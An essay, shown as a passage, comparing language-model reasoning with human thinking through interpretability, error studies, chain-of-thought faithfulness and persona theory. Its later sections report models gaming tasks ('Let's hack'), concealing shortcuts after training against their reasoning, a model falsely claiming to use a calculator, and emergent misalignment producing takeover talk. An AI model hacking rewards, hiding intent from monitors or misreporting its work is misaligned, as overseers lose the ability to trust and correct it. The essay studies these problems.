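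More recent work compares models and people at a coarser level. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what happens in their brains. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposes that the representations a model can put into words form a similar workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the proposal with the human brain. If the proposal is right, models and people may make information available for reasoning in similar ways. They could still use that information differently, and both might compute a sum like 36 + 59 largely outside the workspace.

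### Which mechanisms do researchers find?

Researchers more easily find and report mechanisms that they can understand. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a "biased sample". If half of the prompts they understood showed human-like steps, the share among all the prompts could be anywhere between 12.5% and 87.5%, depending on how the model handled the prompts they didn't understand.

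Selection also affects what researchers see within each case. They name features after concepts they recognise, group similar ones together and leave out weak connections to make the diagram readable. The method used on Haiku also treats as fixed which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, so it can't explain why the head draws on those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied line breaks with probes, because they were testing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. They recommend studying tasks that models do consistently well, since these tend to have clearer mechanisms. This is sensible advice for making discoveries, but such tasks are a poor sample for estimating how often models work in ways people can follow.

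This selection probably makes models' methods look tidier and more human-like than they are, although surprising methods, such as adding by trigonometry, also attract more attention than ordinary ones, which somewhat offsets the effect. Interventions help researchers check individual explanations, because an imagined mechanism is unlikely to predict what happens when they change it. But even a successful intervention can leave much of the process unexplained. To steer Llama's answers about months, for instance, Feucht and colleagues had to make the relevant signals ten times stronger than normal, which they think may mean that other parts of the network also influence the answer.

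Researchers would get a fairer estimate if they chose a representative set of problems before looking inside the model, then reported how much of its behaviour the proposed mechanism explains on every problem, including those where they found nothing they could interpret.

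## Do models make the mistakes that humans make?

Studying a model's internal steps requires access to its parameters, but anyone can collect its mistakes. Mistakes can help distinguish methods that give the same right answers, because those methods may fail in different places. Suppose Dina, Eli and Farah all correctly work out that 58 − 17 is 41. On 52 − 17, Dina correctly gets 35, while Eli and Farah both get 45. Eli always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so he works out 7 − 2 and 5 − 1. Farah borrows a ten to make 12 − 7 but forgets to take it off the 5. On 53 − 17, Eli gets 44 and Farah gets 46. One shared mistake is therefore weak evidence of a shared method, so a teacher has to see where each pupil goes wrong over a whole set of problems.

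### A faulty Python transcript

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that human-looking errors are hardly any evidence of human-like thinking. Its main example is a transcript of a Python programming session in which someone sets *a* to 3, asks for its value, gets 4, and asks again. A person who had to give probabilities for the next line might wonder whether the transcript is fake, or whether the fault is temporary or permanent. The probabilities given by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, may sometimes resemble a person's. The post attributes such resemblances to the task having no clear right answer and to the model being about as good at it as a person who isn't concentrating.

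A commenter replied that this compares the model with the wrong kind of human thinking, because asking someone for probabilities makes them build an explicit theory of what happened. It would be fairer, they said, to ask many experienced Python users for a snap judgement and count their answers. The commenter thought models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, often far better. They said GPT-4 played chess more like a slightly drunk grandmaster in a very fast blindfold game than like a novice trying their best.

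The post's author asked whether a later model that stopped making these mistakes would have to be thinking in a fundamentally different way, and doubted that comparing errors alone could answer this. That seems too pessimistic, since a third sum was enough to distinguish Eli from Farah. Researchers can also test the snap-judgement view. If models err as hurried people do, letting them reason in writing should remove many of the same errors that people avoid by slowing down.

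### Believable conclusions

People tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays." They are much less likely to accept "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors," although both arguments have the same invalid form.

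Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new problems of this kind to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both did better when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The individual arguments that people often got wrong also tended to be the ones that models got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem. This is stronger evidence that models make human mistakes than the overall bias is, because it compares errors on individual arguments.

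The bias has nearly vanished from the better models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when logic and belief agreed, but the models varied a great deal:

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
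|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a likely reason why models confuse the two. They averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it judged valid and over those it judged invalid, and took the difference as a "validity" direction. They computed a "truth" direction the same way, from statements the model judged true and false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Adding the truth direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Plausibility also biased judgments of validity more in models whose two directions were more alike.

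Written reasoning reduced belief bias in Qwen3-14B, as the snap-judgement view predicts. The average advantage of believable content fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a similar effect for confirmation bias. When models had to revise a belief, this bias appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, and written reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. People show more belief bias under time pressure, but some show it even when they take their time and reason aloud.

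### Windmills, toasters and Leo's height

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that shared errors can come from shared strategies. Most people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, because they can compare positions in an order they have already learned. This strategy should work best for items that are far apart in the order. But if people hear that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to link the statements to compare Leo with Zoe. This second strategy should work worst for items that are far apart, because comparing them takes more links.

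Forty people showed both patterns, one on an order they had learned and the other on new names. So did 15 of 18 language models. When the premises contradicted facts a model had learned, such as by reversing the order of US states by population, its immediate answers tended to follow those facts instead of the premises. More written reasoning improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

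The researchers then separated the strategies inside Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that encoded the familiar order damaged the model's immediate answers but not its reasoning from premises. Switching off 32 attention heads that attend to the premises had roughly the opposite effect. Russin and colleagues compare this with people with prefrontal cortex damage, who couldn't put names in order from scrambled premises.

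This similarity goes well beyond one shared mistake, but the strategies are very general. Any system that links premises will tend to fail more often on longer chains. If each link succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of two links succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of six about 74%. The common pattern is good evidence that people and models both link premises, but it doesn't show how either makes a single link.

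### Which cards to turn over

Models can share a human weakness without making the same errors, as another logic puzzle shows. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards, such as 7, 8, D and d, and a rule that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other. They have to choose the cards that could break the rule, which are 7 and d. Fewer than 10% choose correctly, and many choose 7 and D. People do better with rules about duties, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood.

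*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage for problems about duties in all nine models tested. Qwen3-32B got 98.8% of these problems right, compared with 60.0% of those with arbitrary rules. Humans also do better on problems about duties, but their accuracy is much lower.

One explanation for people's errors is matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. This bias leads to the right answer if the rule says that the other side does *not* have a capital letter, because 7 and D are then the cards to check. The models' choices broadly fitted matching bias, except those of the reasoning models on arbitrary rules. Qwen3-32B wrongly chose the card that satisfied the second half of the rule more often when the card didn't match the rule's wording (32.5% of cases) than when it did (17.5%),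 which is the opposite of what matching bias predicts.

### Likely sentences and familiar facts

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 succeeded in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence and in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 sometimes replaced the message with a familiar saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do." People also misread unusual words as common ones, but someone decoding letter by letter would rarely end up with a different sentence.

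The researchers had predicted this weakness from pre-training, which rewards a model for producing likely text. Ciphers are a good test because they separate how hard a task is from how common it is, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. Shifting each letter by 13 places is common online because forums use it to hide spoilers, but shifting by 12 is rare and no harder.

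Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview decoded 92% of messages in the most likely group and 47% in the least likely. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, except on the most likely messages. These scores are also out of date, and a current model can avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the message.

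Newer models still show a related effect: they have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when they have stored both. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the original passage leading up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. But without written reasoning, it could reliably answer questions about only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning reduced this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. People also recall familiar facts more easily, so this weakness is more human than the errors models make with ciphers.

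### Facts that work in one direction

A model may name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. When they documented it in 2023, it looked like a failure to learn something any person would grasp immediately.

Models now have much less trouble recalling facts in reverse. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning cut the difference from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had stored the connection but couldn't always retrieve it. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People also have trouble recalling some things in reverse. Someone who can recite a poem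 may struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

The cause still seems to differ from anything in ordinary human understanding. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the errors to training on text from left to right, rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. Showing a model facts in both orders largely removed the problem. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that networks trained to give better reverse answers stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model can stop making the error without storing the fact as a single item, as we would expect a person to do.

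### Good definitions, bad examples

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this kind of failure, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. They also got roughly 28% of yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

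The researchers explain that this matters for exams, which can test people with a few well-chosen questions because the ways people might interpret a concept are few and orderly. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a teacher can test the definition and infer the rest. The same questions are sure to work for models only if the ways models might interpret a concept are the same as the ways people might.

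That argument is sound, but the error rates are harder to interpret. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a Reddit post, and classifying such posts was one of the models' tasks. Testing humans on the same questions would show how unusual the gap is. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the figures are also too old to describe current models. A milder form of the problem appears in 2026 models, which rate "justice" as emotional when asked but tend to leave emotion out when they list associations for the word.

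### Mistakes about pictures

Image networks have made some of the least human errors. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a photograph. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Later work suggested that networks rely partly on faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't use. In a 2018 experiment, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that altered pictures also affected people's answers when shown for less than a tenth of a second, which fits the comparison with snap judgements.

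Larger models have also become more like people in recognizing objects by shape rather than texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always saw a cat, while typical networks of 2018 mostly relied on texture and classified the animal as an elephant. In 2023, a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters relied on shape in 87% of such cases, compared with 96% for people.

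Models struggled with simple geometry for longer. In 2024, leading models that could describe a complicated photograph often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Models have had similar trouble with human figures made of dots. A plausible cause is that the part of the model that processes the image discards exact positions before the language model can use them. Newer models can enlarge part of a picture or measure it with a program, though people can see that two circles overlap without doing either. Because newer models have these tools, the 2024 results are a poor guide to what they get wrong.

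### A model trained to choose as people do

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to make the mistakes that humans make. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. Its developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim on publication. Pirolli thinks it is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

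In the "two-step task", a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and then looks for treasure there. Suppose the first ship goes to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the first ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch to the second, which usually flies to that planet. People range from one strategy to the other, and many mix the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the Centaur model, notes that Centaur's simulated players reproduce this range. In predicting real players, Centaur had an average loss of 0.51 in natural logarithms, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

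Predicting people's choices this well is an achievement, but it doesn't show that Centaur makes choices the way people do. Like a model predicting a writer's next word, Centaur would benefit from working out what kind of player it was predicting, which the players didn't have to do. Its resemblance to people is also less surprising than belief bias in an ordinary language model, because Centaur's developers trained it directly on people's choices.

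A task outside Centaur's training is a better test of it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and models choose their own goals while learning. The models, which included Centaur, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose differently from people. Someone using Centaur to predict behaviour in a new kind of experiment should therefore check it against real participants first.

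### When the mistakes disappear

A model that makes fewer errors has become more able, but its method may have become more or less like ours. Careful people also overcome belief bias by working through the premises, but they don't answer reverse questions by storing every fact twice, as a model might. Poddar and colleagues wonder whether the best models are turning into formal logic engines, but near-perfect scores can't show whether they are, because a human logician would get them too.

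High accuracy also leaves few errors to compare. For models that reason in writing, researchers can instead count the tokens used, much as they measure people's response times. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

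## Can a model's written reasoning be read as human thought?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit. When researchers asked how it had done this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Haiku learned to explain sums by simulating explanations written by people, but had to learn to do sums internally without such a guide. Explaining and calculating are separate skills, and predicting text doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

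Written reasoning looks human because pre-training data include worked solutions and forum posts in which people try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A model that has learned to continue such text will write "wait, that can't be right" where a person might, however it computes the answer. So human-sounding reasoning is very weak evidence that the model reached its answer the way a person would.

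### Stockings and detergent

People also give confident but false explanations of what they do, which psychologists call confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

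In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

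Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the cause directly. Their evidence was that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments made predictions very similar to the participants' own reports. Haiku's account of how it adds fits this pattern well, since anyone who had been to school could have given it without knowing anything about the model.

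The human evidence is not entirely clear-cut. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid seeming foolish, and that people might report more accurately if interrupted mid-decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the usual reading of the study confuses what caused a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper could accurately report comparing the fabrics without knowing why the last pair seemed best.

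The analogy with people also has limits. A person's theory of why people do things is at least about their own kind of mind. Someone who says they carried the 1 is usually right, because the method they learned to describe is the one they learned to use. A model gets its theory from human writing, so its explanation can be typical of people and still be false of the model. The shoppers, like Haiku, were also explaining a choice they had already made, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer.

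### When the model needs the text

Some problems take too many steps for a model to solve in a single pass through its layers. Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each of which uses one layer and depends on the result of the previous step. If no shortcut exists, a model with 100 layers can complete at most 100 steps before it has to produce a token. It therefore has to write down at least four intermediate results and read them back before it can give the answer.

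When a model needs its written reasoning to complete a task, the text does the same job as a person's rough working. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes Google DeepMind research by Emmons and colleagues, who found that written reasoning is more faithful in these cases. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest large model did worse on hard tasks when it concealed its reasoning from monitors.

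Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, they leave out a lot of how it got there. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95, and 95 × 4 = 380", the second calculation may well depend on the 95 it has just written, but the transcript doesn't show how it found the 95. A person's written working has the same gap, although we can usually fill it in correctly because we know how people learn to add.

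Anthropic found that Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal computation and sometimes didn't. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, features inside the model represented finding the square root of 64, a step that also appeared in its written reasoning. Haiku couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, but it gave a value anyway and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have.

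In a third test, the problem involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to match it, whereas changing the suggestion in the square-root problem didn't change the final answer. A reader who saw only one transcript of each kind might find them equally convincing.

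### Does the model mention what changed its answer?

An experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 closely resembles the one with the stockings. They gave models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on language models, reports that the models then favoured the first option in new questions but gave other reasons for their choice in their written reasoning.

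Later studies put hints in the prompt. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and calculate:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

A low rate means the model often leaves out something that affected its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information about how the answer would be graded. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used the same kinds of hint as an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested two models.

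| Model | Acknowledgement rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% | Young, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% | Young, 2026 |

The newer results are better overall, but the two studies aren't strictly comparable because the rate depends on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young classified the same cases in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also varied with the type of hint, as models acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

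Where someone looks for the acknowledgement matters even more. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. The gap may simply arise because post-training teaches assistants to give tidy answers that leave out most of the working.

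Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily disclose more about what influenced an answer. Young describes another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning and needs discussion, while a helpful one fits in without comment.

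Training can make models more likely to mention the cues that influence their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe training models to report the influence of cues such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". These models almost always mentioned the cues they used, including kinds that the training hadn't covered. Researchers also have to count how often a model cites a cue that made no difference, to check that such reports reflect real influence.

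### What rewards do to the wording

Reinforcement learning for correct answers usually scores only the final answer, but it makes all the text leading to a correct answer more probable. Training can therefore reinforce an odd word that helps the model reach right answers, or one that just happens to appear often in successful solutions. A score based only on the answer doesn't penalise text that people can't follow. The model learns ordinary language in pre-training, but long training of this kind can shift its writing away from that, much as private notes can turn into shorthand.

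DeepSeek saw an early form of this in R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable solutions. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell slightly.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used the words "watchers", "disclaim" and "illusions" where their usual meanings made little sense. These words may have acquired a new use in the model's reasoning, or they may be a meaningless habit. Researchers could test this by replacing them with ordinary words and checking whether the model's answers get worse. If a person wrote "watchers", we might take it as a sign that they felt observed, but it would be a mistake to read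 o3's use of the word that way until someone has run such a test.

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself can also make the text misleading, even though it stays readable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that openly planned to exploit flaws in their tasks, with thoughts such as "Let's hack". Penalising these thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, but it led the models to hide their intent.

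*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

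Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts, but it was probably taking more. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about 46 without mentioning them at the end for every 11 at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes, is to avoid training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

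Anthropic has made similar mistakes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning. The post warns that if a model behaves badly but its reasoning looks innocent, people may wrongly conclude that the behavior was unintentional. Later models could also inherit the problem if developers start their training with transcripts of this reasoning.

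### Can a model detect its own states?

Models may still have some accurate access to their own states, even though Haiku gave a false account of its addition. Researchers usually test whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer couldn't get from the same record of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds the evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

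*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic work that first appeared in 2025, tests self-reports by changing a model's internal activity. In concept injection, researchers find the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, add it during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. In some trials, the model could describe the added concept, in this case as an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The conversation didn't mention capitals, so the model couldn't have taken this answer from it.

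The added pattern might simply push the model towards related words, without the model detecting anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) helps to address this by injecting the concept only while the model processes earlier text. The injection stops before the researchers ask their question, so the model has to draw on what remains in its stored activity. When they asked only whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and about 0.8%.

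The model therefore had information about the injection that it didn't normally express. How far we can trust a "yes" also depends on how common injections are. At these rates, if half of the tests included an injection, about 98% of the "yes" answers would be right. If only one test in a hundred did, about a third would be right.

Noticing that something has changed is also much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation. *Latent Introspection* does not claim that the model monitors its own thinking in a richer sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use. These results give us a reason to test self-reports, but they don't make Haiku's account of carrying the 1 more believable.

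### How to read a transcript

Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two bids for repairing a roof. The model adds up the costs, notes that the manager seems to like the first bid, and recommends that bid because it is cheaper and has a longer guarantee. A sensible reader would check the steps that can be checked, such as the sums, and treat the remark about the manager as a possible influence to investigate. If the model hadn't mentioned the manager's preference, the reader would need to change that detail in the input and compare the recommendations before concluding anything about its effect.

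| Feature of the transcript | What it supports | What it leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long sum that gives the total cost | The total is right, if the sum checks out | Whether the model used the total to decide | Change the total in the text and let the model continue |
| A remark about the manager's preference | The preference may have affected the choice | How much it mattered | Remove the preference from the prompt |
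| No mention of which bid came first | Very little | Whether the order affected the choice | Swap the bids |
| "The guarantee gives me peace of mind" | The model can write as a cautious buyer would | Whether anything like relief affected the choice | Change the guarantee, then look for related internal activity and alter it |

The company should run each test several times, because a model's answers can vary by chance. It can also check the prices and the guarantee against the bids, which is worth doing however the model reached its recommendation. A good argument for the first bid is still good even if the model wrote it after choosing its answer.

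Changing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes is a useful test, but the results don't carry over from one task to another. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the written reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the models' answers varied considerably between tasks. A company that had found the model's reasoning reliable for roof repairs would therefore need to test it again before relying on it to choose between job applicants.

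## When does treating a model as a human character predict what it does?

A company can't test a model on every task before using it, so it has to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. People make such predictions about a new employee by forming a view of the person's character. Marks and colleagues argue that the same approach often works for AI assistants, and they explain why with a theory called the persona selection model.

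A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a model has learned to simulate from its training data. In one example story, a woman asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to work out what David wants and what he might do to get it. Pre-training data describe huge numbers of people, fictional characters and robots, so the model learns to simulate many kinds of character. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. According to one theory, this character's traits largely determine how the system behaves.

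The network that produces the character needn't work like a person. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described carrying the 1, as an educated person would, although its network had added in another way. The theory can therefore explain why a model behaves like a human even when its network works differently. It also suggests that treating a model as a human character will fail to predict behaviour that depends more on the network than on the character.

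### What produces the character?

People who accept that the assistant is a character still disagree about the network that produces it. Some picture the network as a "masked shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories wearing a friendly face. On this view, the network has its own goals, which may be nothing like a person's, and it plays the assistant only because this serves them, so it could stop. Others compare the network to an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulation and has no goals at all. If they are right, understanding the character tells us nearly everything about what the system will do. On the shoggoth view, predictions based on the character could fail in the situations that matter most.

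Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism chooses among characters. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to a livelier character whenever a user loses interest. None of the characters would be trying to prolong the conversation, but the system would behave as if it were. A model could also deceive people this way. If developers trained it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would answer honestly, so a test for lying would not detect the deception.

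A coin-flip experiment gives some evidence about these views. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that said a coin flip would decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped as the coin landed, before giving the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, Claude usually favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the same model gave the two sides about equal probability.

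A neutral simulation of a fair coin wouldn't do this, so the strictest operating system view seems to be wrong. But the result doesn't show that there is a shoggoth. The assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. In other cases, the network still looks like a text predictor. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message, it continued them as if they were part of a programming file.

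There is reason to expect developers' training to reuse characters, because a network that can already simulate thousands of people pursuing their goals needs only small changes to simulate a helpful assistant, whereas building a new kind of goal-directed system would take much larger ones. But networks have learned to play Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, without any text to learn a character from. More reinforcement learning could therefore produce behaviour that no character explains, particularly in tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it still might.

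### Training a model to write insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards, its output also included statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow bad behaviour produces many others.

To explain it, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would write such code. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant. If the prompt is x and the response is y, each possible character gets a new weight:

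new weight = old weight × P(y given x and this character)

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Here is the calculation for three characters, with invented numbers:

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 94% | 1% | 37% | 2% |
| Careless | 5% | 20% | 39% | 35% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 24% | 63% |

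Two examples are enough to make the malicious character the most likely one. A malicious programmer probably has other bad intentions too, so the model's behavior also changes in conversations unrelated to code.

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach students how to find the flaws, all three characters would probably have provided it. If each did so 90% of the time, the calculation would multiply every weight by the same number, and rescaling would return them to 94%, 5% and 1%. This fits the experiments, in which the broader bad behaviour disappeared when researchers kept the same code but changed the prompts to request it, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches a very different lesson from praising the child for actual bullying.

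Real training adjusts the network's parameters and doesn't keep a list of characters, so the calculation is only a way of thinking about the result. But it suggests a further test. Flaws that look like honest mistakes should mainly make a model careless, while flaws that someone has plainly tried to hide should make it malicious.

The model also doesn't change as a person would. Someone who spent a month writing insecure code for an employer wouldn't normally start wanting to take over the world. But if all we knew about a programmer was that they secretly put flaws in customers' software, we would suspect them of other things. In this theory, training changes the assistant the way new evidence changes a reader's opinion of a character. Imagining what practice would do to a person may therefore give the wrong prediction of what training will do to the model.

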